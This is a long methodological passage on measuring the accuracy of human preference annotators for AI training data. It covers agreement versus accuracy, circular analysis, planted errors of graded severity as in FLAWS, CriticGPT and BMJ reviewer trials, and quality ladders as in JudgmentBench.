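The annotators did not reaffirm 11% of their explanations, and 38% of items had at least one such error. Legitimate variation also remained, since items still averaged 1.28 labels each after the researchers kept only labels that the other annotators accepted. Annotators' judgments of their own explanations sometimes conflict with their colleagues' judgments. One item asked whether a price "as low as 5 or 6 cents" contradicts the claim that newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5. The annotator who had answered yes later rejected her own reason, while two of her three colleagues accepted it.

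Researchers could use the same procedure on response pairs. Someone who chose the long sunlight answer for its extra facts would probably stand by that reason, whereas someone who trusted its figure might withdraw theirs after reading a colleague's arithmetic. The procedure still misses mistakes that nobody recognizes on a second look. It also assumes that people have a settled view to return to, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions. In two datasets, typical annotators, not just a few unreliable ones, gave inconsistent scores on similar prompts. Some of these differences may be justified, since the prompts were not identical.

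### Why agreement is not accuracy

Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. A researcher can work backwards from 68% agreement to 80% accuracy (or to 20%, which gives the same agreement) only if mistakes are equally likely on every pair.

Suppose instead that both annotators prefer longer responses. They are right on 98% of pairs where the better response is longer and on 40% of pairs where it is shorter, and each kind makes up half the data. Their accuracy falls to 69% while their agreement rises to 74%. Working backwards from that agreement would give an estimated accuracy of 85%. If they always chose the longer response, they would agree on every pair but be right on only half of them.

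In general, if *a* is the average accuracy and *v* is the variance of accuracy from pair to pair,

agreement = 1 − 2*a*(1 − *a*) + 2*v*.

Agreement overstates accuracy whenever some pairs are harder than others, because any variation in difficulty increases *v*. Dubois and colleagues found that a single annotator agreed with the majority vote of three others 66% of the time. If mistakes were independent and equally likely on every pair, each annotator would be right about 74% of the time. But the annotators chose the longer response in 62% of cases and the response with a list in 69%. If these preferences were partly bias, true accuracy is lower.

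Kappa does not solve this problem. Like every measure of agreement, it does not use a gold label, so it cannot measure accuracy. Its formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). With shuffled pairs and no ties, chance agreement is 50%, so the length-loving annotators get a higher kappa than the independent ones (0.48 against 0.36) despite being less accurate. Kappa can also fall to near zero when nearly every answer is the same. In *PairPref*, one checker approved all 200 pairs on a question about how well the pairs were controlled, and the other approved 199. They agreed on 99.5%, which is also the agreement expected by chance from such lopsided answers, so kappa was 0. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to these measures, advises researchers to match the measure to the task and to state what they want it to capture.

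The same caution applies when researchers compare new labels with old ones. In de Langis and colleagues' study, annotators matched the original labels on 59% of pairs, close to the 63% agreement reported for the original dataset. The similar rates suggest that the two projects were consistent, but they do not show which label was right on the other 41% of pairs.

### One dataset, two formats

The way researchers ask the question can also change the gold label. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (CoMeDi workshop, 2025), Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 graduate students judge 720 response pairs from a public Anthropic dataset in two formats. In one format, the students rated each response by itself from 1 to 5. In the other, they compared the two responses and could call a tie. Two students judged each pair, and each student judged the same material in both formats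 at different times.

Direct comparison had no clear advantage over ratings. Two students gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs when they compared the responses directly, and on 54% when the researchers derived verdicts from their ratings. A student's own verdicts matched across the two formats only 60% of the time, so changing the format altered the verdict about as often as changing the person. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format, and reversals made up 12% of cases. A researcher who used a student's ratings as the gold label for that student's comparisons would record an accuracy of 60%.

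Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that students disagreed strongly about mostly different pairs in the two formats. The two sets of disputed pairs overlapped by 25%, and the correlation between the sizes of the disagreements was about 0.2. They conclude that difficulty depends more on the format than on the pair, but with only two judgments per pair, chance alone could produce much of this result. For example, if the same fifth of pairs were hard in both formats, with a 40% chance of strong disagreement each time, and the rest had a 5% chance, the overlap would still be only 28% and the correlation between strong disagreements 0.19.

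Their LLM results are another reason to be cautious about agreement. They derived labels from small models by checking which response each model predicted better. Most pairs of models had a kappa above 0.8, but the models agreed with the students much less than the students agreed with each other.

Comparison did better than rating in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where experts judged aesthetic quality. Individual experts' rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared items, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they rated them. The experts used the rating scale very differently, with one giving the highest or lowest score 10% of the time and another 81%. The better format seems to vary with the task, so it is safest to collect the gold label and the judgments being tested in the same format.

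### Measuring the gap

Gretz and colleagues used ratings to measure quality and separate comparisons to test the ratings. Ten crowdworkers read each of 30,497 arguments and said whether they would recommend it to a friend for use in a speech. An argument's score was the share who said yes, with more weight on reliable annotators. The researchers then sorted pairs of arguments into four groups by the difference in score, sampled 150 pairs from each group, and had seven annotators choose the better argument in each pair. The researchers dropped pairs on which fewer than 70% of the annotators agreed.

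| Difference in score | Pairs dropped | Higher-scoring argument won |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | 15% | 66% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 13% | 74% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 6% | 90% |
| Over 0.75 | 3% | 100% |

Gretz and colleagues treated the comparisons as correct and tested the scores against them, although the right-hand column looks like an accuracy curve. Dropping contested pairs makes accuracy look slightly higher than it is. About 127 pairs remain in the closest group, so its 66% has a margin of error of 8 points. The widest gaps are rare, with fewer than 1% of all possible pairs differing by more than 0.75.

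The low figure for close pairs does not mean that the annotators were guessing. The 70% rule presumably removed pairs whose seven votes split four to three. Random voting would produce that split 55% of the time, but only 15% of the closest pairs split so evenly. In about a third of the rest, the majority preferred the lower-scoring argument, so the scores were often wrong about a difference on which annotators largely agreed.

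The scores were noisy. When the researchers randomly split each argument's ten votes into two sets of five, the scores from the two sets had a correlation of 0.42. A standard formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), converts this into a reliability of about 0.59 for a score based on all ten votes, so roughly 41% of the variation in scores is noise.

Asking the annotator how large the difference is would be cheaper. Dubois and colleagues let annotators call a response "better" or "slightly better", and about 18% of the labels were "slightly better", but the guidelines told annotators to use that option as little as possible. The student annotators in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, who had only generic instructions, called the difference small in 44% of judgments, large in 36% and absent in 20%. The two studies used different responses, so the instructions may not explain the whole contrast, but 18% probably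 understates how many pairs seemed close. Strength labels also fail on misleading pairs. An annotator fooled by the confident sunlight answer may well call it clearly better, and the researcher will then count her mistake as one made on a pair with a large gap.

Differences between reward model scores have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on the average HelpSteer2 ratings and compared its scores for the two responses in each pair. The average difference was 1.57 where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most called a tie. It was 1.34 where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, so the model scored the responses in many divisive pairs almost as far apart as those in pairs with an agreed winner.

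### When the same votes define the gap and the accuracy

Suppose five people compare each pair of responses. The researcher takes the majority's choice as the gold label, the margin of victory as the quality gap, and the share of votes for the majority as the accuracy. Accuracy is then 60% for pairs that split three to two, 80% for four to one, and 100% for five to zero. It rises with the gap, and would do so even if the two responses in every pair were identical and everyone voted by tossing a coin. Average accuracy would then be 69%.

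*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists this kind of error as circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to sort their cases and to test a claim about them, so noise looks like an effect. A simulation in *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide to analyzing psychiatric brain scans, shows how large the error can be. The simulation had two groups of 80 samples, each with 20,000 random measurements unrelated to the group. A program that selected the most promising measurements using the full data appeared to identify the right group 91% of the time. When selection and testing used separate data, it scored between 45% and 56%.

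The remedy for annotation is to split the votes, using three of the five to define the gold label and the gap and the other two to measure accuracy. Accuracy on null pairs would then average 50% at every margin. Dubois and colleagues did something similar when they compared one annotator with the majority of the others, and Gretz and colleagues collected fresh comparisons to test their scores. Splitting cannot remove a bias that all the voters share, such as a preference for long answers, because both sets of votes will reflect it.

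### How a noisy gap flattens the curve

Splitting also leaves fewer votes to measure the gap, so the measured gap is noisier. The effect on the accuracy curve is easiest to derive when F is the cumulative normal curve, as in Thurstone's model, and there are no lapses or other biases. An annotator with sensitivity *b* picks response A if *b* × *D* + *e* is positive, where *D* is the true gap and *e* is random variation in her impressions, with variance 1. Her accuracy at a true gap of *D* is therefore F(*b* × *D*).

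The researcher knows only a measured gap *d*. Let the true gap be *d* + *u*, where *u* varies normally around zero with variance *t*². The annotator now picks A if *b* × *d* + *b* × *u* + *e* is positive. The random part, *b* × *u* + *e*, has variance 1 + *b*²*t*², and dividing by its standard deviation gives

P(choose A) = F(*b* × *d* / √(1 + *b*²*t*²)).

With *b*, *t* and *d* all equal to 1, apparent accuracy is F(0.71), or 76%, instead of F(1), or 84%. The apparent threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.95.

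Part of the loss comes from wrong gold labels. With these numbers, the true gap has the opposite sign from the measured one in 16% of pairs, so the researcher counts some correct choices as errors. The annotator actually picks the better response about 82% of the time.

The noise lowers apparent accuracy more for good annotators than for weaker ones. An annotator with *b* = 3 would be right 99.9% of the time at a true gap of 1, but she appears to be right only 83% of the time, seven points more than an annotator with *b* = 1. Apparent accuracy cannot exceed F(*d*/*t*), which is 84% here, however sensitive the annotator is.

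This derivation suits a quality ladder on which the researcher treats every step as equal and the real steps vary around that size. Scores built from votes, like those for the arguments, need a further correction because the measured gap varies around the true one. A very large measured gap is then partly luck, and the true gap is smaller on average. If true gaps follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the measured gap has reliability *λ* (the Greek letter lambda), the curve becomes

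P(choose A) = F(*b* × *λ* × *d* / √(1 + *b*²(1 − *λ*))).

With the reliability of 0.59 from the argument scores and *b* = *d* = 1, apparent accuracy is 69%. The logistic curve has no exact equivalent, but multiplying the slope by the reliability is a fair approximation when the effect is moderate or the measurement error is small, according to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*.

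More votes on each argument would make the measured gap more reliable, which would raise the apparent accuracy above 69%. With 40 votes instead of 10, the reliability would be about 0.85 and the apparent accuracy would be 79%.

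## Planted errors of graded severity

Votes and ratings give only a noisy measure of the quality gap between two responses. A researcher who plants an error in a copy of a sound response avoids part of this problem, because she knows which version is better and exactly where they differ. She still has to find out how much worse the error makes the copy, which is difficult.

### Building the pairs

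Suppose a user asks how to use dried kidney beans in a slow-cooker chilli, and a chatbot answers: "Soak the beans overnight and drain them. Boil them hard in fresh water for ten minutes, then cook them on low with the other ingredients for eight hours. Kidney beans get their name from their shape."

The researcher first asks a competent cook to confirm that the answer is sound, because a mistake in the original would carry over into the copy, and readers might react to it instead of the planted one. For the same reason, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can find errors in scientific papers, started from 623 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference. In a weaker paper, a model could find a genuine mistake and lose marks for missing the planted one.

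Next she picks an error from a taxonomy, which is a list of types such as wrong figures, missing steps and false statements. She might make three faulty copies:

- In the trivial version, kidney beans get their name from their smell.
- In the moderate version, the beans cook for two hours instead of eight, and dinner is full of hard beans.
- In the serious version, "Boil them hard" becomes "Leave them". Raw kidney beans contain a toxin that boiling destroys, and a slow cooker on low may never get hot enough to do the same. A handful of them can cause hours of vomiting.

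A taxonomy makes the experiment repeatable. If every type of error appears at every level of severity, the researcher can also separate the effect of severity from the effect of type. She can't do so here, because each level has its own type. But a fixed list may not suit the text. Xi and colleagues instead have a language model list the main claims of each paper and then write one error that undermines each claim.

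She then has to check that the change is an error and that it creates no others. Cooking the beans for seven hours instead of eight, for example, might do no harm. A change can also make the text inconsistent. If "eight minutes" becomes "twelve minutes" in the sunlight answer but the distance and the speed of light stay the same, the response contradicts itself, and a reader can catch the error by dividing the distance by the speed. Xi and colleagues let their models alter several passages to keep a paper consistent. People checked 59 errors planted by each of the two models and accepted 90% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 97% of those by GPT-5. The rejected ones mostly restated an assumption or a limitation that the paper already had.

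Edits that fail to lower quality look like annotator carelessness in the data. If 5% of the edits make no difference to quality, a perfect annotator will pick the "correct" version in only half of those pairs and score 97.5% overall, so a fitted curve would give her a lapse rate of 5%.

Edits can also leave traces that have nothing to do with quality, such as a change of tone in the middle of a paragraph. In an OpenAI study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained language models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did badly, which suggests that the edits left no simple giveaway.

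People who neither wrote the edits nor will compare the responses then grade how serious each error is. The researcher pairs each faulty copy with the original, shuffles the order, and shows each annotator only one of the three pairs made from the same response. Otherwise the annotator would learn the correct version from the first pair and use it to judge the next. With 30 original responses there are 90 pairs, and each annotator judges 30 of them, ten at each level. The researcher should also mix in ordinary pairs, because someone who sees 30 pairs of near-identical texts in a row will soon start looking for the changed word.

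The error rate at each level is the share of pairs in which annotators chose the faulty copy. With the correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier, the study needs about 547 judgments per level, or 55 annotators. It needs more if judgments of the same pair also tend to agree.

### Harm, loss of quality and visibility

"Severity" can mean at least three things. Harm is the damage that results if a reader acts on the error. Loss of quality is how much worse the error makes the response as an answer to the prompt. Visibility is how likely a reader is to notice the error.

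Harm and loss of quality often go together, but an edit can ruin a response without making it harmful. If an edit turned the chilli recipe into instructions for lentil soup, the response would lose nearly all its value, but nobody would fall ill. How visible an error is depends on the reader as much as on the text. A cook who knows about the toxin will see at once that the boiling is missing, but most people will think leaving beans in water sounds like ordinary kitchen advice.

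Suppose a share *v* of annotators notice the difference between the two versions and know which is right, while everyone else guesses. Accuracy is then

*v* + (1 − *v*)/2 = ½ + *v*/2.

The table gives invented but plausible values for the three edits.

| Edit | Harm if believed | Share who see the error (*v*) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name comes from the smell | None | 90% | 95% |
| Two hours instead of eight | A spoiled dinner | 60% | 80% |
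| No boiling | Hours of vomiting | 20% | 60% |

Accuracy falls as harm rises, even though every annotator in this example is doing her best. A researcher who used harm as the quality gap would get a curve that slopes down instead of up, and might conclude that annotators don't care about food poisoning. Average accuracy over the three edits is 78%, but this average is a poor measure of how well the labels would protect a user.

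The choice of scale depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know which dangerous errors annotators miss should plot accuracy against harm, whatever shape the curve takes. Loss of quality is the natural scale for the kind of curve Thurstone described, though it predicts accuracy well only if annotators can perceive the loss. Visibility will predict accuracy best, but partly because the two are almost the same measurement. The researcher needs to estimate visibility from a separate group of readers. If she uses the same people whose accuracy she is plotting, the curve must rise, just as it does when the same votes define both the gap and the accuracy.

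The kind of severity graders measure depends on their instructions. Graders who see both versions, with the change marked and its effect explained, can judge the harm without spotting the error themselves. If they see only the faulty copy, their grades will reflect both how serious the error is and how easy it is to notice, and they may rate the serious version of the recipe as harmless.

### Ratings of equally small edits

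Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, give good reason to use graders rather than rely on edits of the same size or a ranking of error types made in advance. They wrote Chinese descriptions of photographs of people and changed one character in each to make a mistake about the person's age, gender, clothing color or type of clothing. Participants saw the faulty description with the photograph in one condition and with a correct description in the other. Eight photographs, four errors and two conditions made 64 items.

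Sun and colleagues asked twenty-five university students to rate the quality of every faulty description from 0 to 100, without telling them that the descriptions contained errors. They gave the same items to several language models, including GPT-4o. The table shows the average ratings implied by the fitted model, where a lower rating means a more severe error.

| Error | People, photograph | People, text | GPT-4o, photograph | GPT-4o, text |
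|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of clothing | 53 | 59 | 59 | 87 |
| Age | 53 | 51 | 46 | 78 |
| Clothing color | 33 | 38 | 48 | 79 |
| Gender | 25 | 26 | 37 | 70 |

Changing one character caused a much more severe error in some places than in others. Even when participants could see the photograph, errors about clothing type and gender differed in severity by 28 points. Seeing the photograph made errors about color and clothing type seem worse, by nearly 6 points each, but hardly affected the other two types. So the severity of an error depends on what the reader can compare it with.

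The order of the error types was not stable either. In a 2020 experiment, van Miltenburg and colleagues found color errors the most severe, followed by gender, clothing type and age. In a follow-up study, Sun and colleagues found gender errors the most severe, followed by color, age and clothing type. They suggest that the difference may come from testing people in a laboratory instead of online, and from no longer showing the correct description next to the photograph. Using the 2020 ranking for the new participants would have put two pairs of levels in the wrong order.

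These ratings measure loss of quality rather than harm, since a caption that gets the color of a man's shirt wrong hurts nobody. Visibility may have affected the ratings, because participants responded faster to gender and color errors, which they rated as most severe. Those errors may have been easier to see, or people may need less time to give a very low score, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

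LLM judges would cost less than human graders, but their ratings did not match human ratings well. People who had the photograph rated color errors 20 points lower than age errors, while GPT-4o rated them no lower. GPT-4o also rated the same errors about 30 points higher when it saw text instead of a photograph, while human ratings barely changed. Of the models tested, only ByteDance's Doubao ranked the errors in the same order as people did, and it separated them less clearly. DeepSeek-V3, which works only with text, matched human ratings most closely overall. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a researcher would have to check that against human ratings for her own kind of error.

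### Planted flaws in medical manuscripts

In a trial published in 1998, Godlee and two colleagues planted eight weaknesses in a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, was about to publish, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Smith (1997), then editor of the journal, wrote in the editorial *Time to open up the black box of peer review* that nobody found more than five and 16% found none. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference to the number found.

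Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, came closer to a graded design by planting nine major and five minor methodological errors in each of three papers. They sent the papers to 607 *BMJ* reviewers, some of whom received training between papers. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Training had only a small effect.

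Some "major" errors were much easier to notice than others. Reviewers noticed biased randomization (a flawed way of assigning patients to treatments) more often than any other error. Among reviewers who recommended rejection, over 60% identified it, about twice the average rate for major errors. They were much worse at noticing problems with the context of the study. If errors with the same grade can differ this much, a researcher who plants only one or two per level may measure the peculiarities of those errors. Planting several different errors at each level would reduce that risk.

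Reviewers also differed in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishing, reports a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of major errors found in the first paper. If every reviewer had the same chance of finding any given error, independently of the other errors, the standard deviation would be at most √(9 × 0.287 × 0.713), or about 1.36. The observed variance is nearly twice the maximum this allows, which implies an average correlation of at least 0.12 between finding one error and finding another. The correlation of 0.1 assumed in the sample sizes above is therefore reasonable. Some of the observed correlation may come from how thoroughly reviewers write up the errors they notice, rather than how many they notice.

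These counts may understate what reviewers noticed. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from a *BMJ* experiment with eight planted errors recalled telling the editors that the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listing three, and offering to look more closely if they wanted more. A reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to continue. However, Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who did not recommend rejection reported fewer errors than those who did, and under 40% of them identified the biased randomization. They had no such reason to stop early, so reviewers probably did miss at least some of the errors they didn't report.

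### Bugs that contractors planted in code

McAleese and colleagues planted errors on a larger scale. They were training CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes criticisms of computer code, and needed programs with known faults. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing a colleague's work. The contractors also had a language model that criticized code, and the researchers asked them to check that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this requirement, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably harder to detect.

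Other contractors from the same pool then reviewed the code without help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and typically spent around 50 minutes on an example. They still caught substantially fewer of the planted bugs than either CriticGPT or an ordinary version of ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors writing shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge (of particular software libraries, for example), and then to the difficulty of the bugs. Most preference annotation involves much less expertise and time, so annotators comparing two programs in a minute or two would presumably miss more.

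The study also compared the planted bugs with bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own and contractors had caught during ordinary data collection. The planted bugs were more severe on average, and people found them harder to catch. The bean example has the same pattern, since its most serious error is the easiest to miss.

McAleese and colleagues note that the natural bugs were in the sample because somebody had already noticed them. The planted bugs had to be hard to notice. Natural bugs that nobody caught are missing from the comparison and may be just as subtle as the planted ones, so the results don't show that natural errors are mild and obvious. Estimating the difference properly requires a separate kind of experiment, with planted and natural errors matched on the same code.

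Some errors slip past a first annotator. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on responses from ChatGPT's training data that one annotator had rated flawless, most of them not code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, human reviewers who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the response had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. When a second annotator rated such "flawless" responses without a critique, the rating was similarly poor only 6% of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only responses that CriticGPT had flagged, and some of the problems it flagged didn't exist, which could have misled the reviewers. But the figures suggest that a second annotator working unaided misses many of the errors the first one missed.

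### How filtering changes the errors that remain

FLAWS goes further in selecting for subtle errors, because the model that writes the errors also filters them. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 4,025 errors and GPT-5 wrote 9,154. A fresh copy of the same model then removed the errors it judged invalid, about 1%, and those it judged too easy. Xi and colleagues next discarded edits that they could not match to the original text. They gave each remaining altered paper to another fresh copy, told it that there was an error, and discarded the error if the model found it.

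| Errors remaining | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Judged valid | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| Not judged too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| Matched to the original text | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| Not found by the same model | 1,560 | 632 |

After these steps, 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's remained. Nearly all of the difference comes from the earlier question about whether an error was too easy, where GPT-5 rejected 81% of the valid errors and Gemini 16%. The last step removed similar shares of what was left (47% for Gemini and 53% for GPT-5), so the difference is not evidence that GPT-5 is much better at finding its own errors. The two models may have applied different standards or written different errors, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which.

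Xi and colleagues removed papers that would not compile and kept one error per paper, which left 713 altered papers. They tested five language models from 2025 on these papers but did not test people. Each model could flag up to ten passages as containing an error. GPT-5 did best. It flagged a planted passage in 39% of papers, and its first choice was a planted passage in 9%. All five models did worse on the errors that GPT-5 had written. For example, DeepSeek Reasoner found 39% of Gemini's errors and 28% of GPT-5's.

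These low scores cover only the errors that survived the filters. The filters had a good chance of removing any error that a model of this generation could easily find, so the scores are a poor measure of how often such models would catch errors in general. The remaining errors may also be harder for people to find, to the extent that people and models overlook the same things, but nobody tested this. Every error is supposed to break a central claim of its paper, so the filters made the errors harder to notice without lowering their intended severity.

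In an experiment with several severity levels, filtering out the errors a model finds can also shrink the differences between levels. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of finding an easy error and a 20% chance of finding a hard one. At a severity level where 80% of the errors are easy, it finds 68% overall. At a level where only 20% are easy, it finds 32%. If the researcher runs the model once and discards the errors it finds, a second run would find 50% and 24% of the remaining errors. The difference between the levels has shrunk from 36 points to 26, and if human annotators struggle with the same errors, their accuracy curve will be flatter as well.

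OpenAI's contractors followed a less strict rule, which keeps an error if the model misses it at least once in three attempts. If the model finds an error with probability *q* on each attempt, the error passes with probability 1 − *q*³ under this rule and 1 − *q* under a rule that allows only one attempt. An easy error with *q* = 0.8 therefore survives 49% of the time under the contractors' rule and 20% of the time under the single-attempt rule. For an accuracy curve, the safest course is to keep every valid error, record how often a model finds it, and use that rate as a rough measure of how visible the error is.

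### Finding an error and choosing between two responses

Reviewers of manuscripts and code look for errors in one text, whereas preference annotators choose between two. A 30% catch rate is not comparable to 75% accuracy on pairs, because guessing helps much more with pairs. An annotator who guesses is right on half of all pairs, while a reviewer who has noticed nothing will hardly ever describe the planted flaw by luck. If reviewers who catch 30% of flaws had to choose between the sound and the flawed manuscript, and guessed whenever they saw no flaw, the formula ½ + *v*/2, with *v* = 0.3, would give them an accuracy of 65%.

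In a simpler form of the search task, annotators judge only whether a response contains an error. Someone who flags 40% of responses at random will catch 40% of the faulty ones, so a catch rate means little unless we also know what share of sound responses that person flags. McAleese and colleagues found a similar pattern in their language models. Criticisms that listed more problems were more likely to include the planted bug, and models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

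Thurstone's model shows how much results on the two tasks can differ. Suppose an annotator's impressions of sound responses average one standard deviation higher than her impressions of faulty ones, and she flags any response that falls below her personal threshold. If her threshold is low enough that she flags only 7% of sound responses, she will catch 31% of faulty ones. If she flags half of the sound responses, she will catch 84% of faulty ones. When she has to choose between a sound response and a faulty one, her threshold doesn't matter, and she picks the sound one 76% of the time if her impressions of the two are independent.

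With planted errors, the annotator's impressions of the two versions won't be independent, because the versions share nearly all their words. Whatever she likes or dislikes about the recipe applies to both copies and cancels out. If the correlation between her impressions is 0.8, the same formula gives an accuracy of 94%. Seeing the versions together also shows her where to look. A reader who would have passed over "Leave them in fresh water for ten minutes" may stop when she sees an instruction to boil them hard in the other version, and wonder why the boiling is needed. Accuracy on planted pairs can therefore overstate how well annotators would do on two independently written recipes, only one of which leaves out the boiling. A researcher who degrades the whole response instead of one detail loses some of this direct comparison.

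McAleese and colleagues also had contractors choose between two responses with natural errors. They had ChatGPT attempt hard programming problems many times and paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to say which was correct and could not run the code. They also saw criticisms written by a language model, but these did not help significantly. The quality gap, as measured by the tests, was the same in every pair, but the contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder.

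## Quality ladders built by controlled degradation

In a quality ladder, two responses differ throughout the text rather than in one wrong number or missing step. A ladder with five levels gives ten pairs: four are one level apart, three are two apart, two are three apart and one is four apart. The researcher can then plot annotator accuracy against how many levels apart the responses are, provided that the levels are in the right order and about evenly spaced.

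### Four ways to build the steps

Suppose the prompt asks for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The researcher could tell a language model to write an excellent letter, a good one and an intermediate one. The order of quality then depends on how well the model follows the instructions, and a model told to write a good letter may produce an excellent one. The labels also don't set the size of the steps, so the quality gap between intermediate and good may not equal the gap between good and excellent.

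She could also give the prompt to models of different sizes. Larger models in a family usually write better, so ranking the letters by model size should be right on average, but the small model may sometimes write a better letter than the large one. Size is easy to quantify, but doubling it does not add a fixed amount of quality.

A checklist gives a firmer order. She lists what the letter needs, such as the date the boiler failed, a deadline for the repair and a mention of an earlier email, and removes these requirements one at a time. Each version then contains everything in the version below it plus one more item, so it must be better by the checklist's criteria. Each step removes one item, but some removals reduce quality more than others. Leaving out the earlier email weakens the letter slightly, while leaving out the deadline may mean the boiler stays broken through the winter.

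Finally, she could write a program that damages the letter by a set amount, for instance by deleting the last 30% or 60% of its sentences. The program controls the exact amount of damage, but the loss in quality depends on the text. The versions are in the right order only if more damage makes the letter worse, which is doubtful if the letter ends with three lines of pleasantries and the program deletes those.

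Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, illustrates how unequal such steps can be. He degraded five well-known literary passages in several ways and had a language model, DeepSeek R1, score every version out of 10. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the score by 0.4 points on average, making the author's voice generic lowered it by 2.3, and simplifying the structure lowered it by 2.8. All the changes together lowered it by 5.6 points, less than the sum of the separate losses. The effect of a change also varied by text. A generic voice lowered the score of the Virginia Woolf passage by 5.7 points and that of the George Orwell passage by 0.4. Human readers might give other scores, but a researcher who applies edits like these one after another has little reason to expect equal steps in quality.

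### Lawyers on a three-level ladder

*JudgmentBench*, the main experiment with human annotators, used prompted levels. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote responses to 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favor or preparing questions for a first interview with a defendant. For each task, the instructions differed only in whether they told the model to aim for an excellent, good or intermediate standard. Changing the standard changed the target for analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance all at once. The model wrote 50 responses to each task at each level, or 4,500 in all.

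The annotators were 51 lawyers with between 3 and 35 years of experience. For each task they worked on, lawyers received one response from each level and judged all three pairs. The form did not allow ties, and the instructions told lawyers to follow even a slight preference, including when the choice felt like a coin toss. They made 1,530 judgments, an average of 17 per pair of levels on each task, and typically spent just under two minutes on each judgment.

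Overall, they chose the higher level 66.9% of the time, with a 95% margin of error of nearly 5 points. The researchers also pooled the votes for each task to see which level got more.

| Pair of levels | Tasks in which the pooled votes favored the higher level |
|---|---|
| Good against intermediate | 28 of 30 |
| Excellent against good | 25 of 30 |
| Excellent against intermediate | 29 of 30 |

These are counts of tasks, so they do not show how often a single lawyer was right. *JudgmentBench* reports single judgments by pair of levels only for 300 comparisons that 12 lawyers later repeated in a follow-up on length. In their original judgments, these lawyers preferred excellent to good 64.2% of the time and excellent to intermediate 74.4% of the time. If the two steps were equal and the lawyers followed a logistic curve without lapses, 64.2% for one step would imply 76% for two. The observed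 74.4% is close to that, so the steps may well be equal, but the margins of error are at least 9 and 6 points respectively, and many uneven ladders would also fit.

About a third of all judgments went against the ladder, but this is not the lawyers' error rate, because the gold label depends only on each response's level, while the lawyers judged the responses themselves. Some "good" responses were probably better than the "excellent" ones they were paired with. Suppose the higher level produced the better response in 80% of pairs, and the lawyers picked the better response 80% of the time. They would then choose the higher-level response in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of judgments, close to the observed figure.

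The gold label also assumes that the lawyers agree with the prompt's definition of quality. Those with up to seven years of experience chose the higher level about 74% of the time, while those with 20 years or more did so only 55.7% of the time. The senior group had just seven members, so this could reflect a few people's habits. If the difference is real, the senior lawyers may have read less carefully, or they may want something from a legal memo that the six settings do not describe. The ladder cannot separate these explanations because the prompt is its only standard of quality.

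### Why pooled votes recover the order

The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to rank the three levels in each task from the votes, then compared that ranking with the intended one. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is correct, 0.5 when two neighboring levels are swapped, and −1 when the order is reversed. The correlation averaged 0.908 over the 30 tasks, and the ranking matched the intended order exactly in at least 22 of them.

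Voting alone could explain why the figures in the table, which average 91%, are so much higher than 66.9%. A majority of 17 independent votes, each with a 66.9% chance of being right, is right about 93% of the time. If each vote had only a 55% chance of being right, it would take a little over 200 votes to reach the same accuracy.

Voting works this well only if errors do not cluster on particular tasks, and the lawyers' errors do not seem to have done so. Two lawyers who judged the same task and pair of levels favored the same level 55.3% of the time, close to the 55.7% expected if every vote independently had a 66.9% chance of being right. It probably helped that the lawyers usually saw different responses from the same levels, so the flaws of any one response affected few votes.

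How closely pooled rankings match the intended order depends heavily on the number of votes. The least experienced lawyers, with at most three years in practice, chose the higher level in 74.6% of judgments, more than any other group. But their pooled rankings had a correlation of only 0.571 with the intended order, because the group had only three members and therefore few votes to pool for each task.

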